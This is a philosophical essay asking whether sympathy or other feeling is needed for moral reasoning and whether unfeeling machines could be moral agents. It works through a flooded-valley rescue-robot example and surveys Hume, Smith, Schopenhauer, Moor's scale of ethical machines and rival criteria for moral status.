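# Is sympathy necessary for moral reasoning? Feeling, moral judgement and artificial moral agents

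## What it means to say that morality needs feeling

Moral reasoning is thinking about what one ought to do, and for whose sake. Some philosophers hold that it depends on feeling, either sympathy for others or any emotions at all. Others hold that reason alone is enough. The modern debate began in Britain in the early eighteenth century. It now matters in practice because people build machines to make decisions with moral consequences, and those machines may well feel nothing.

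Suppose a valley is flooding and a rescue robot has room for only some of what it finds there: a rock, a cloud of mist, a tree, a shrimp, a dog, a child and a companion robot that talks. The rescue robot has good sensors and extensive knowledge but no experiences of any kind. It does not pity the child, and the companion robot's pleas do not move it. What would it need to choose well?

Part of the answer is factual. Water will not damage the rock, the mist will disperse whatever the robot does, and the shrimp may be better off in the flood than on deck. Nobody needs pity to learn these facts, but they settle only what the flood will do to each thing, not whether it matters. The robot could predict the dispersal of the mist and the drowning of the child equally well, but to choose well it has to treat the child's death as a terrible loss and the mist's dispersal as unimportant.

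The robot could go wrong in two ways. Over-extension is giving moral concern for its own sake to something that does not warrant it, as the robot would if it strapped the rock into the last seat on the grounds that rocks deserve rescue too. Under-extension is withholding that concern from something that does warrant it, as the robot would if it left the dog behind as though it were a suitcase. People worry both that an unfeeling reasoner might care about nothing and that it might care equally about people, rocks and clouds. In the valley the two errors are connected, because giving the last seat to the rock would leave the child without one.

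The rock and the child are easy cases, and almost everyone would agree that a reasoner that got them wrong had failed. The tree, the shrimp and the companion robot are harder because people disagree about whether they matter morally. Even a robot that correctly identified everything that matters morally would still have to decide between the dog and the child.

### The words for feeling

Affect means felt states that are pleasant or unpleasant, including emotions and moods. Suppose a human volunteer is also standing on the bank. Her dread as the water rises is affect, even if she dreads only losing her car. Sympathy is concern for another because of how things go for them, so she feels sympathy only once she is afraid for the child.

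Affective empathy is coming to feel something like what another person feels, and it can produce the opposite feeling to sympathy. If the child is splashing about happily, unaware of the danger, affective empathy would give the volunteer slight delight while sympathy alarms her. Prinz (2011) draws this contrast in *Against Empathy* using the example of a drug addict taking another hit. Empathy might make an onlooker feel joy, while concern makes the onlooker worry about the addict.

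Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry gives the example of someone who infers that a woman is sad from her diagnosis and from general knowledge of what depression is like. The rescue robot, as described, could have this kind of empathy and could even be excellent at reading faces.

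Two further states are easy to confuse with these. In emotional contagion, a person catches a feeling from others, perhaps without noticing its source, as when panic spreads through a crowd. In personal distress, another's suffering upsets me, but I am upset for myself rather than for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child, where one mourner might catch the sadness of the room, imagine how the parents feel, sympathise with their loss and be upset at being kept from important business elsewhere. Because these states occur together, they are hard to measure separately, and an experiment on "empathy" may concern any of them.

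The word "empathy" entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*. Before that, writers used "sympathy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) notes that the Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" to mean sharing what another feels, whereas present-day authors often use it to mean concern. Readers today can therefore mistake Hume's "sympathy" for kindness.

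All these terms except cognitive empathy presuppose experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of seeing a square, an experience that need not feel good or bad. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that do feel good or bad, such as the pain of a burn. A creature that saw shapes and colours but never felt good or bad would be conscious without being sentient.

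Behaviour alone does not show whether either is present. Philosophers illustrate this with the "zombie", an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. As Semler describes it, a zombie might scream and snatch its hand from a hot stove while feeling no pain. The companion robot in the valley poses the same problem, since its pleas would sound the same whether or not it had experiences.

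A moral patient is something whose treatment matters for its own sake. Other writers call such a thing "morally considerable" or say that it has moral status. If the rock in the valley were a gravestone, the family's grief might give the robot a good reason to save it, but the rock would still not be a moral patient. On one reading of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, people should avoid cruelty to animals because it may lead them to mistreat other people, rather than for the animals' sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the question of status arises for infants, animals, trees, ecosystems and mountains, and some philosophers hold that status comes in degrees.

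A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Toddlers are clearly moral patients, but on Semler's account they are not yet moral agents, because they can act but lack moral concepts. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions or was built to make them. The rescue robot is one in this thin sense. Philosophers dispute whether any machine is, or could be, a moral agent in the full sense.

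### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that morality needs feeling may mean any of these:

- Recognition: a reasoner needs feeling in order to recognise who matters.
- Motivation: a reasoner needs feeling in order to be moved to act.
- Judgement: a reasoner needs feeling in order to make a moral judgement at all.
- Understanding: a reasoner needs feeling in order to understand why something is wrong.

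The claims predict different failures. If the recognition claim is true, the robot cannot make the morally relevant distinction between the child and the mist, and it will load the wrong things or load at random. If recognition is possible without feeling but motivation is not, the robot will rank the child first but will not move. Hume and Kant are the classic opponents on whether motivation requires feeling.

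The judgement and understanding claims are stranger, because either could be true of a robot that behaves faultlessly. When the robot drives off with the child aboard, a defender of the judgement claim will say that it has only sorted objects under a label that human beings use for judging. A defender of the understanding claim will say that it knows that leaving a child to drown is wrong in roughly the way a tourist knows a local by-law, without grasping why it is wrong. *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) defends a version of the understanding claim, and Semler argues against it. People who mainly want the right passengers on the boat may care little about these two claims, but those who want to know whether the robot deserves credit, or whether to trust it in a flood nobody planned for, have more reason to care.

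The claim also depends on which feeling an author has in mind. Prinz distinguishes six ways in which empathy might be a precondition of moral judgement: as an ingredient of it, as its immediate cause, as a stage in acquiring the capacity for it, as a guide to what deserves praise or blame, as part of its justification, and as the motive for acting on it. He rejects all six, but holds that moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration. Morality could therefore need affect without needing sympathy, and evidence that it does not need sympathy is little evidence that it does not need affect.

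The claim that morality needs feeling is stronger than the claim that morality benefits from it. Prinz grants that empathy sometimes alerts people to a wrong they would have missed, as when a speaker sees a listener wince and regrets a remark. But the speaker could have learned the same thing by being told. Examples of feeling improving moral thought or conduct show only that feeling can bring about the improvement, while the necessity claims require that nothing else could.

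### Human beings and any possible reasoner

The claim that morality needs feeling can be about what human beings need, given how they develop, or about what any possible reasoner would need. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first does not establish the second. Similarly, many children learn to count on their fingers, and perhaps some could not have learned otherwise, but this does not show that a calculator needs fingers to add.

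In 1751 Hume, in *Of the General Principles of Morals*, asked whether moral distinctions hold for "every rational intelligent being", as truths do, or depend wholly on how human beings happen to be made, as our sense of beauty does. Kant took the first view in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. He held that a moral law carries absolute necessity, so the rule against lying is "not valid for men alone" but binds other rational beings too. This claim about whom the law binds makes it awkward to hold that the law's authority depends on a human emotion, but it does not by itself explain how an unfeeling being would come to know the law or obey it.

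The claim that humans need empathy for morality can mean at least three things. A person might need empathy every time she makes a moral judgement, or only while growing up. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, argues that the developmental claim remains possible, at least for the part of morality that deals with other people's needs rather than with rules and prohibitions. She notes that adults may still make particular moral judgements without empathy once they have developed the capacity. A third possibility is that human morality evolved out of the empathy of our ape-like ancestors, which could be true even if some people now make moral judgements without empathy.

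These versions call for different evidence. A single human being who had never felt sympathy but reasoned well about morality would refute both the claim that every human being needs it and the universal claim that every possible reasoner does. A machine that reasoned well about morality without sympathy would refute only the universal claim. Findings about children or psychiatric patients, however many, could not establish that every possible reasoner needs feeling. That would take an argument that feeling is part of what recognising, judging or understanding is. People who talk loosely about cold machines often seem to me to move from the human claim to the universal one without giving that argument.

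### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral judgement, knowledge or fact depends on emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on it begins with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman spent a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour, unpaid. A few days later the neighbour mentioned a diving course they might both enjoy. The handyman, seeing a chance for the favour to be returned, said that he would love to go but did not have the money. The neighbour went alone. Most people who hear this feel something against the neighbour and also think that he behaved badly, and sentimentalists hold that the moral verdict depends on emotion in some way. Some say that emotion explains why people have the thought, others that the thought partly consists of emotion or is about emotion. Some say that the wrongness itself has to do with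 how people respond, and others that emotional responses are central to justifying or understanding the verdict. These positions are logically independent, which matters when asking whether a robot could make moral judgements. If wrongness depended on human responses, an unfeeling machine might still learn to detect it, much as a colour-blind person can use an instrument to find out which paint is red.

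Rationalism is the family of views on which moral judgement or knowledge comes from reason. Hume was not a rationalist, but he presented the case for rationalism fairly. People argue constantly about whether an action was just, but not about whether someone is beautiful. A defendant in court first denies the facts and then argues that, even if they were true, the act was lawful. Reasoning settles the first point, so the rationalist sees no grounds for supposing that a different faculty settles the second. Some rationalists think moral truths are something like truths of arithmetic, which a being without emotions could discover and then ignore. Others, including Kant, place morality in practical reason, the reasoning by which we decide what to do. Hume himself suspected that reason and sentiment work together in almost every moral conclusion. On his view, reasoning establishes the facts and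 draws the distinctions, but the final verdict probably depends on an inner feeling that nature has given to the whole species. If he is right, a robot without feelings could do that reasoning but could not reach the verdict.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale for classifying machines as ethical agents, which writers on the subject still use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor describes the lowest grade, the ethical impact agent, as a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that must pay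 out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's examples are the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent has these abilities as well as consciousness, intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are about things) and free will, as normal adult humans do.

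The rescue robot's place on the scale depends on its program. If it had a fixed instruction to load warm bodies first, it would be an implicit agent and would leave the shrimp behind without considering it. If it could question why warmth should count, and set the rule aside when the rule gave a bad answer, it would be closer to an explicit agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The scale has no separate grade for feeling. It includes consciousness only at the top, together with free will, and a being could be conscious without having sympathy.

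Moor thought that robot ethics should aim for explicit ethical agents, and that these could do without consciousness. He compared them to a chess program, which plays well without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it well. He conceded that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and suggested giving them a theory of those needs and a list of behavioural signs to watch for. He imagined a robot distributing aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and deciding whom to help first, perhaps more fairly than people would. Véliz holds that explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, because nothing without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Moor would judge the rescue robot by its choices and the reasons it could give for them, whereas on Véliz's view a machine that feels nothing could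 save a child without acting for a moral reason.

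## The argument that only sympathy can find those who matter

Moor's robot would work from a theory of human needs, so its designers would already have settled whose needs count. Defenders of the recognition claim think that nobody can settle this without feeling. Their argument, pieced together from several authors, runs:

1. Moral reasoning requires sorting things that matter for their own sake from things that do not.
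2. Facts that a reasoner knows without feeling anything do not do this sorting.
3. Sympathy does it, because one can feel only with what can feel.
4. Nothing unfeeling could do the same.

They conclude that a reasoner without sympathy cannot reason morally.

In this argument, "sympathy" must have its older sense of sharing another's feeling. *Taking Sympathy Seriously*, a defence of sympathy for animals, distinguishes sympathy *with* a fellow creature from sympathy *for* it. Only sympathy *with* something seems to require that the thing has feelings. A gardener may be concerned for a wilting tree without supposing that it feels anything, so being concerned for something does not show that it can feel.

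The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Bare facts might not be enough to distinguish the child from the rock, but an unfeeling reasoner might also have a rule from its builders, or the practical reason that Kant thought all rational beings share. Premise 4 rules these out. Even so, the argument as it stands applies only to reasoners who feel nothing. It would not apply to a person who never sympathised but did feel anger and guilt, unless defenders add that no other feeling could stand in for sympathy. Prinz, who thinks moral judgements are built from emotions like anger and guilt, would deny that.

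A reasoner without sympathy would care about nothing or about everything, depending on where its concern is supposed to come from. If sympathy supplies the concern, the volunteer on the riverbank would have none without it. She could still predict what the flood will do, but nothing she predicted would trouble her. If the concern comes from elsewhere, such as an engineer who programs the rescue robot to protect whatever it finds, the robot has concern but no way to direct it, so it has no more reason to give the last seat to the child than to the rock.

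The robot might also sort things consistently but by the wrong feature, which neither prediction covers. If it loaded passengers in order of resale value, it would probably take the companion robot before the dog, yet it would be neither indifferent nor equally concerned about everything. At most, then, the argument gives a reason to doubt that an unfeeling reasoner would sort things correctly, but no reason to expect one mistake rather than another.

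### How sympathy is supposed to work

The thought that we can sympathise only with something that has feelings draws on older accounts of how sympathy works. Hume gave the most detailed one in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. In his vocabulary, an impression is a felt experience, such as fear, and an idea is the fainter copy we have when we merely think of fear. The two have the same content and differ only in liveliness.

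Suppose the volunteer infers from the child's face and cries that the child is afraid. So far she has only an idea of fear. But she also has a constant and very lively awareness of herself, and on Hume's theory this liveliness spreads to the idea of anything she connects with herself. The child resembles her, is close by, and may be a relative. Each of these relations enlivens her idea of the child's fear a little more, until the idea turns into fear and she is frightened too.

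Hume introduced this mechanism to explain why people care so much about their reputations. He observed that people of good family who lose their money often go away to be poor among strangers, because contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both relatives and neighbours. Although he was not trying to work out who matters morally, later readers might think the mechanism can identify them, since the volunteer can catch fear from the child but not from the rock, which has none. Hume thought animals catch feelings this way too, and wrote elsewhere in the *Treatise* that fear, anger and courage often pass from one animal to another.

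Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gave the main role to imagination. He argued that we cannot sense another person's pain, even when our own brother is on the rack, because our senses never carry us beyond our own bodies. We can form an idea of his pain only by imagining ourselves in his place, and doing so makes us feel a weaker version of what we imagine. Smith used this to explain why a crowd watching a slack-rope dancer twists and balances along with the dancer. He thought sympathy depends more on the other person's situation than on the emotion they display. For example, a furious man does not make bystanders furious until they learn what provoked him, and before that they tend to side with whoever he is shouting at.

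In his 1840 essay *The Basis of Morality*, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer made the largest claim, that compassion is the only source of genuine justice and kindness. He held that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it purely for someone else's good. This requires another person's suffering to move me as directly as my own, so I must in some way identify with the sufferer. Since "I do not live in his skin", I can do this only through a mental picture of him. The result is compassion, a direct participation in another's suffering. Schopenhauer rejected the theory that a compassionate person briefly hallucinates that the pain is their own. In his view, we know all along that the other person is the one suffering, and we feel the distress in them.

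Schopenhauer extended compassion to animals and complained that European ethics had left them out, an omission he blamed on Judaism in openly antisemitic terms. He retold the story of William Harris, a hunter who shot a female elephant in Africa and returned the next morning to find her calf beside the body. The calf came up to the hunters and put its trunk around them as if asking for help. Harris wrote that he felt as if he had committed a murder.

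That story makes the argument about as persuasive as any example could. Harris had presumably known for years that elephants were living animals that could be hurt, but he had shot one anyway.

The idea still has supporters. The philosopher of mind Luke Roelofs, quoted on Sentientism's page *Luke Roelofs*, holds that "a secular morality has to come from the systematisation of empathy" and describes empathy as a way of understanding sentient beings. Systematising empathy presumably means making it consistent, so that a person who pities her own dog has to think about pigs too. Roelofs's version therefore gives reason a large role, though it starts from feeling.

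### Three jobs for sympathy

Harris may have learned from the calf that young elephants grieve. He may have known that already, and learned that an animal's grief should count when someone is deciding whether to shoot. Or he may have already accepted in a general way that it counts, and seen for the first time why.

Sympathy might play any of three roles in this argument. It might let us detect which things can feel, lead us to choose feeling, rather than size, intelligence or usefulness, as what counts, or show us why feeling counts. The argument is much more plausible for some of these roles than for others, and people who find it convincing may be thinking of one role while drawing a conclusion about another.

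In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton (2023) uses an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum to distinguish noticing from valuing. Two people are riding the subway. One is well aware that a woman in the carriage is uncomfortable, while the other is paying her no attention. This difference in attention matters because nobody can respond to discomfort they have missed. But someone can notice the woman's discomfort without seeing that it gives anyone a reason to help, as a pickpocket looking for a distracted victim might.

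### Detecting who can feel

One objection is that using sympathy to detect feeling is circular. If the volunteer sympathises with the child only because she already believes that the child can feel, then she is using that belief, rather than sympathy, to tell the child from the rock, and an unfeeling reasoner could hold the same belief.

The classic accounts support this objection, because in each of them some judgement about the other's state comes before the shared feeling. Hume wrote that when we sympathise, we first think of the passion as belonging to someone else, "as we conceive any other matter of fact". Schopenhauer made compassion depend on a mental picture of the sufferer, and he quoted with approval Jean-Jacques Rousseau's claim that we suffer only as far as we judge that the other suffers.

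There are other ways to reach that judgement. Semler points out that someone might tell a reasoner that a person is in pain, or the reasoner might know which brain activity goes with pain and check for it. The rescue robot could use either method.

A defender might answer that sympathy does not always require a prior belief about minds. Perhaps infants catch feelings from the people around them, through emotional contagion, long before they have any such beliefs. This may well be true, and it may even be how human beings first come to believe in other minds. But a face or a cry is enough to set off this kind of contagion, so the companion robot's pleas could set it off just as well as the child's. Detecting faces and cries is useful, but a camera and a microphone can do it too.

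Smith's account offers a better answer. If we can form an idea of another's pain only by imagining ourselves in their place and feeling some of it, then the belief depends on feeling, and the objection has the order backwards. But we can imagine ourselves in the place of almost anything, as Smith recognised. He observed that we pity a man who has lost his reason, although the man laughs and sings and has no sense of his misfortune. We even pity the dead for lying in the cold without company, which Smith explained by saying that we lodge "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies". A corpse has no more feeling than the rock does. I may learn what I would feel in its place by imagining myself there, but I cannot learn whether it feels anything.

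So premise 3 looks false as a description of what people do. A defender could rescue it by treating "feeling with" as a success word, like "seeing". Someone who hallucinates a dagger does not see one, and likewise a mourner would only seem to feel with the corpse. But feeling with someone and only seeming to may feel the same to the mourner. To tell them apart she has to know whether the corpse can feel, so she still needs the belief.

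Schopenhauer used an estimate of who suffers how much to decide how far compassion for animals should go. He thought it should not stop people from eating meat. He argued that the capacity for pain rises with intelligence, so northerners would suffer more from going without meat than animals do from a quick death they do not foresee. The argument suits people who want to eat meat, and its factual claim is doubtful.

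Modern defenders also want to correct sympathy. *Taking Sympathy Seriously* argues that sympathy is a proper basis for moral concern about animals and can have an objective footing if we distinguish "enlightened" from "folk" sympathy. If sympathy becomes enlightened by learning what animals can feel, then we are again using that knowledge to tell which animals feel. Kasperbauer, in *Rejecting empathy for animal ethics*, is more sceptical. He considers research on animals some of the best evidence on whether empathy is the main process that produces moral concern, and he finds problems with all six empirical claims about empathy that he examines.

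Even if human sympathy made no mistakes, it would be only one way of finding out what can feel, so premise 4 is false for this task.

### Choosing feeling as the thing that counts

The sentimentalist has a good reply. Suppose the robot works out, without any sympathy, that the dog can feel and the rock cannot. It can also work out that the dog is furry and the rock is not, that the dog weighs less, and that only the dog will need feeding. Why should it sort them by the capacity to feel rather than by fur? The facts would allow thousands of ways to sort them, so something else had to determine the choice, and the sentimentalist thinks it was affect.

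Someone who gives this reply concedes the whole circularity objection but still gives feeling a role, much as Hume did when he left the facts to reason and the verdict to sentiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on sentimentalism offers a reason to suspect that emotion has shaped the standards we use. Humans condemn the sort of behaviour that makes them angry anyway, and that also angers other apes. If we had chosen our standards by reason alone, this match would be a coincidence.

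I doubt that the match proves so much. Anger and reason might both respond to someone getting hurt, and then there would be no coincidence to explain. If affect did pick the standards that humans use, that would be a fact about human history, and some other reasoner might still have reached them another way.

Hutton argues more directly that paying closer attention to the non-moral facts is never enough by itself to reach a moral conclusion. Moral concepts differ in meaning from non-moral ones, and he doubts that anyone can validly infer a moral conclusion from purely non-moral premises, apart from a few trivial cases. His example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that progress could sometimes justify capital punishment. Tolstoy then watched an execution by guillotine in Paris, saw the heads come off and heard them thump into the box, and at once became certain that no theory of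 progress could justify it. He already knew how a guillotine works, and being reminded that severed heads make a noise when they fall would not have been much of an objection to his theory. Hutton concludes that something more than attention changed Tolstoy's mind, and proposes that it was emotion.

This supports premise 2, but it supports premise 4 much less. The gap between facts and values shows that a reasoner needs something besides non-moral facts, but not that this has to be a feeling. Philosophers have proposed alternatives, including a rational intuition of moral truths. Tolstoy's case also fits poorly in an argument about who matters, because at the guillotine he changed his mind about whether it was permissible to kill the condemned, not about whether they were moral patients. He may also have felt horror at the killing more than he shared the prisoners' feelings, so even if emotion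 changed his mind, there is no particular reason to credit sympathy.

Sympathy may not be the only possible basis for choosing the criterion. *Sympathy and subjectivity*, which asks how people should treat animals if animals' mental states have no felt quality, considers the view that pain is simply an objective evil. It describes this kind of realism about value as very hard to believe and says it would make moral knowledge mysterious. It then gives two alternatives. The philosopher Peter Singer grounds moral value in sympathy ordered by reason, much as Roelofs does, while T. M. Scanlon grounds moral requirements in what nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's approach does not obviously begin from sympathy, so it is at least a rival basis for the criterion, although it may draw the boundary in a different place.

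The argument that sympathy is necessary is stronger for choosing a criterion of who matters than for detecting who meets it, but it is still incomplete. Its defenders have shown that the facts do not settle which criterion to use. They have not yet shown that only feeling could settle it, or that the feeling would have to be sympathy.

### Taking someone else's word for it

Even if the sentimentalist is right that somebody had to feel something before anyone could know that suffering counts, every reasoner might not have to feel it, because most people learn most of what they know from others. A cook with no sense of smell can learn that the milk is off by asking someone in the kitchen, and the rescue robot could learn in the same way that the dog matters and the rock does not.

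How well this works depends on what the informants pass on. If they give the robot only a list of things that matter, it will have no way to judge whether a creature missing from the list matters. But if they tell it that anything that can suffer matters, it can investigate for itself whether shrimps can suffer. It might well do this better than its informants, who may never have thought much about shrimps.

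A natural objection is that the robot learned its criterion from informants who felt something, and would have had none to apply without them. That may be so, but this is a much weaker claim than the original argument, which was that a reasoner without sympathy cannot tell who matters. The objection requires only that someone felt something at some point in the criterion's history. That is no reason to expect a machine that learned from human beings to fail to distinguish children from clouds.

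Schopenhauer allowed something similar within a single life. He thought a just person need not feel compassion on every occasion, since it "would often come too late". People of good character learn once and for all what injustice does to others, and so form the rule to harm no one. He compared such principles to a cistern that stores water from a spring that does not always flow. He would not have agreed that the principles could do without compassion. He thought that when someone is tempted to keep a valuable object they have found, picturing the distress of the person who lost it brings them back to honesty more easily than anything else. But that example concerns the strength to follow a rule. If a person can use stored principles when she feels nothing, it is hard to see why someone else could not use them too.

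Testimony is not enough when the informants disagree. Some people will tell the robot that the tree matters for its own sake and others will say that this is nonsense, and it cannot believe them all. But feeling does not obviously help either. The companion robot's pleas may move the volunteer, but she will still not know whether it can suffer.

### Showing why suffering counts

The last job is the hardest to test, because a reasoner might classify everything correctly and still fail at it. The idea is that sharing another's pain gives a person a grasp of what is bad about it that merely learning it is bad does not.

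Semler replies with the example of an octopus. Many people believe that hurting an octopus is wrong because it can suffer. None of us can fathom what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we understand that its suffering is bad and why it is bad. Our understanding therefore cannot come from sharing its experience.

The example is especially awkward for anyone who accepts Hume's account of how sympathy works. On that account, sympathy grows stronger with resemblance, and an octopus resembles us about as little as any animal that people worry about hurting. If we identified moral patients through sympathy, the octopus should be among the last we identified. People seem instead to be persuaded by evidence that octopuses feel pain, together with a view they already hold about pain.

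A defender can reply that everyone who has this view about pain has been in pain. Perhaps a person must have suffered to see why any suffering matters, and can then extend the lesson to creatures whose suffering she cannot imagine. Semler acknowledges that the people in such examples are conscious, and that the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness remains partly speculative. The octopus example therefore shows that we can see why a creature's suffering counts without sharing it, but leaves open whether someone who had never suffered could see this. However, the defender is now asking only for acquaintance with pain, which a person can have without ever having sympathised. A hermit who had once burned his hand would have it, even if he had never felt anything for anyone else.

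## Drawing the boundary by principle: rocks, clouds, trees and animals

A rule that excludes rocks is easy to write. If the rescue robot's builders told it to save only members of the human species, it would never consider a rock or a cloud again, but it would also leave the dog to drown. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, a survey of theories about who matters, Sebo calls this rule arbitrary. A species is roughly a grouping by shared genes, and he sees no reason why having particular genes should make someone matter. An unfeeling reasoner therefore needs a rule supported by a good argument that doesn't rely on pity for the dog.

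### Arguments for different boundaries

One old proposal is that only rational agents matter for their own sakes. On this view, a being can have claims on others only if it can have duties, and it can have duties only if it can ask what it ought to do. 1000-Word Philosophy (2022) notes that this would plausibly include any rational aliens. But it would exclude infants, who act on impulse rather than for reasons. If the child in the valley is eight months old, a robot strictly following this rule would leave the child behind with the rock. Defenders can say that the potential for reason is enough, but they must then explain why a capacity someone does not yet have should protect them now.

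The best-known alternative is sentience. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed asking of animals, "Can they suffer?", and Peter Singer made the same question central to *Animal Liberation* in 1975. The argument for sentience can be made without appealing to sympathy. To save something for its own sake is to save it because the outcome is better for it. Nothing can be better or worse for a thing that never feels anything good or bad, so the rock would be no worse off if the flood cracked it.

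This partly answers the sentimentalist's question of why the robot should sort things by sentience rather than fur. Whether drowning is bad for the dog depends heavily on its capacity to suffer and not at all on its fur. The argument still needs the premise that what is bad for the dog gives someone else a reason to act, and no fact about dogs establishes that premise.

The argument also depends on the idea of interests, and sentience matters only as one theory of who has them. Singer held that nothing can have interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. On another theory, a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, so a being with goals but no feelings might have interests. On a third, a creature's life goes well when it develops as its kind normally does, so a tree has interests because drought can stunt it. The rock has no interests on almost any such theory, so the robot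 could leave it behind without deciding which theory is right, but it would have to decide before it could deal with the tree.

Kenneth Goodpaster argued in his 1978 article *On Being Morally Considerable* that trees deserve moral consideration because being alive is the only criterion for it that is not arbitrary. Trees need water and light, so people can benefit or harm them. He thought that pleasure and pain evolved because they help some organisms stay alive, and that it would be odd to care about this means of survival while giving no weight to the lives it serves. Sebo restates this argument by asking why the means of survival that animals happen to have should matter more than those that plants have.

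One answer is that a capacity's origin does not determine what is valuable about it. Music may have begun as a way of attracting mates, but few people would say that a symphony matters only as a courtship display. Pain could likewise have evolved to protect life and still be bad in a way that the death of a tree is not. But Goodpaster's view is less extreme than it may sound, because he separated whether something counts morally from how much it counts. A robot that followed his view could give the tree some weight and still always choose the dog.

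The philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics goes further. Floridi, who has also argued, with J. W. Sanders, that agents without minds can be moral agents, treats everything that exists as an informational object, roughly a bundle of properties and the ways it can change and interact. He holds that each object has some worth simply because it exists as an organised thing, and that damaging or destroying it is to that extent bad. Part of his case is historical. People once cared only about their own group, and some later extended their concern to all humans, to animals and to all living things. Each time, they gave up a restriction that had come to look arbitrary, and Floridi thinks the restriction to living things is arbitrary too.

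He makes the worth of mere existence very small and lets stronger claims override it. But his criterion does not help a robot with one seat left, because everything in the valley counts and the robot still needs a further principle to rank the candidates.

### Including mountains on purpose

The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood also included rocks, for a different reason. Andrews (1998) explains in *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics* that Plumwood rejected the strong form of panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present throughout nature. The strong form says that everything is conscious, and she thought it would lead people to respect a river only so far as it resembled a human being. She held instead that each natural thing has mindlike qualities of its own. Some animals can choose and imagine, plants have an overall goal in living, and a mountain is the product of a long process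 with a history, a direction and a potential for change. She counted all of these as forms of intentionality, which she took to be the mark of mind, and concluded that we owe respect to valleys, rivers and stones as well as to animals. She also hoped to avoid any ranking with humans at the top.

Andrews disagrees with almost all of this. He makes the especially good objection that everyone already knew natural processes shape mountains, and calling those processes mindlike adds no new fact about them. He compares using the word this way to trying to win over someone who believes chickens are mere automata by telling them that automatism is a kind of soul activity. He also doubts that Plumwood can avoid a ranking, because once humans and daisies both have intentional capacities, anyone can put humans back at the top by counting those capacities or comparing their complexity.

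Andrews's other main objection is that Plumwood's criterion would give moral status to machines. She accepted this, but he thinks our intuitions against it are so strong that we should reject any criterion that implies it. He added, in 1998, that even the keenest believers in machine intelligence had not seriously argued for liberating computers. This part of his case is weaker now, because not everybody shares the intuition any longer. Sebo and Long argue in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that people will owe some AI systems at least some consideration within a few years.

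The table below applies each criterion to the candidates in the valley.

| Criterion | Rock | Mist | Tree | Shrimp | Dog | Child | Companion robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agency | No | No | No | No | Probably not | If old enough, or if potential counts | If it acts for reasons |
| Sentience | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Very probably not | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
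| Interests | No | No | If biological needs are enough | If it feels, or if needs are enough | Yes | Yes | If it feels, or if goals are enough |
| Life | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mindlike qualities (Plumwood) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organised existence (Floridi) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Plumwood and Floridi knew that rocks differ from children, and on reflection they still gave rocks some moral standing. Concern for a rock is therefore an error only if some narrower criterion of moral standing is correct. Anyone who cites such concern as proof that a reasoner has gone wrong is assuming a narrower criterion and needs to argue for it.

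Concern for rocks might also make little difference to what the robot does. Plumwood wanted people to give equal weight to the significant needs of every natural thing, but a rock has no significant need to stay dry. A robot that shared her view could respect the rock and still give the child the seat. It would put the rock in the boat only if it also mistakenly believed that the flood would harm the rock.

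Plumwood's concern for stones does not seem to come from an excess of sympathy either. Andrews distinguishes care respect, which comes from sympathetic attention to a particular individual, from Kantian respect, which people owe to anything with some general attribute such as rationality. He thinks her ethic is closer to the Kantian kind, because it extends respect to whatever has intentionality.

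### Conscious beings that feel neither pleasure nor pain

Sentience may also be too narrow a criterion. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, since they see, think and pursue goals, but they are not sentient, because they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. A Vulcan might spend decades advancing science because she judged it important, yet take no satisfaction in a discovery.

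Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human being. He admits this is something of a brute intuition, but he also gives an argument. He imagines people whose feelings are only ever very slightly pleasant or unpleasant. If they matter as much as everyone else, it would be strange if losing that last trace of feeling made a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, real people with muted emotions presumably matter less than people with intense ones, which he finds obviously false.

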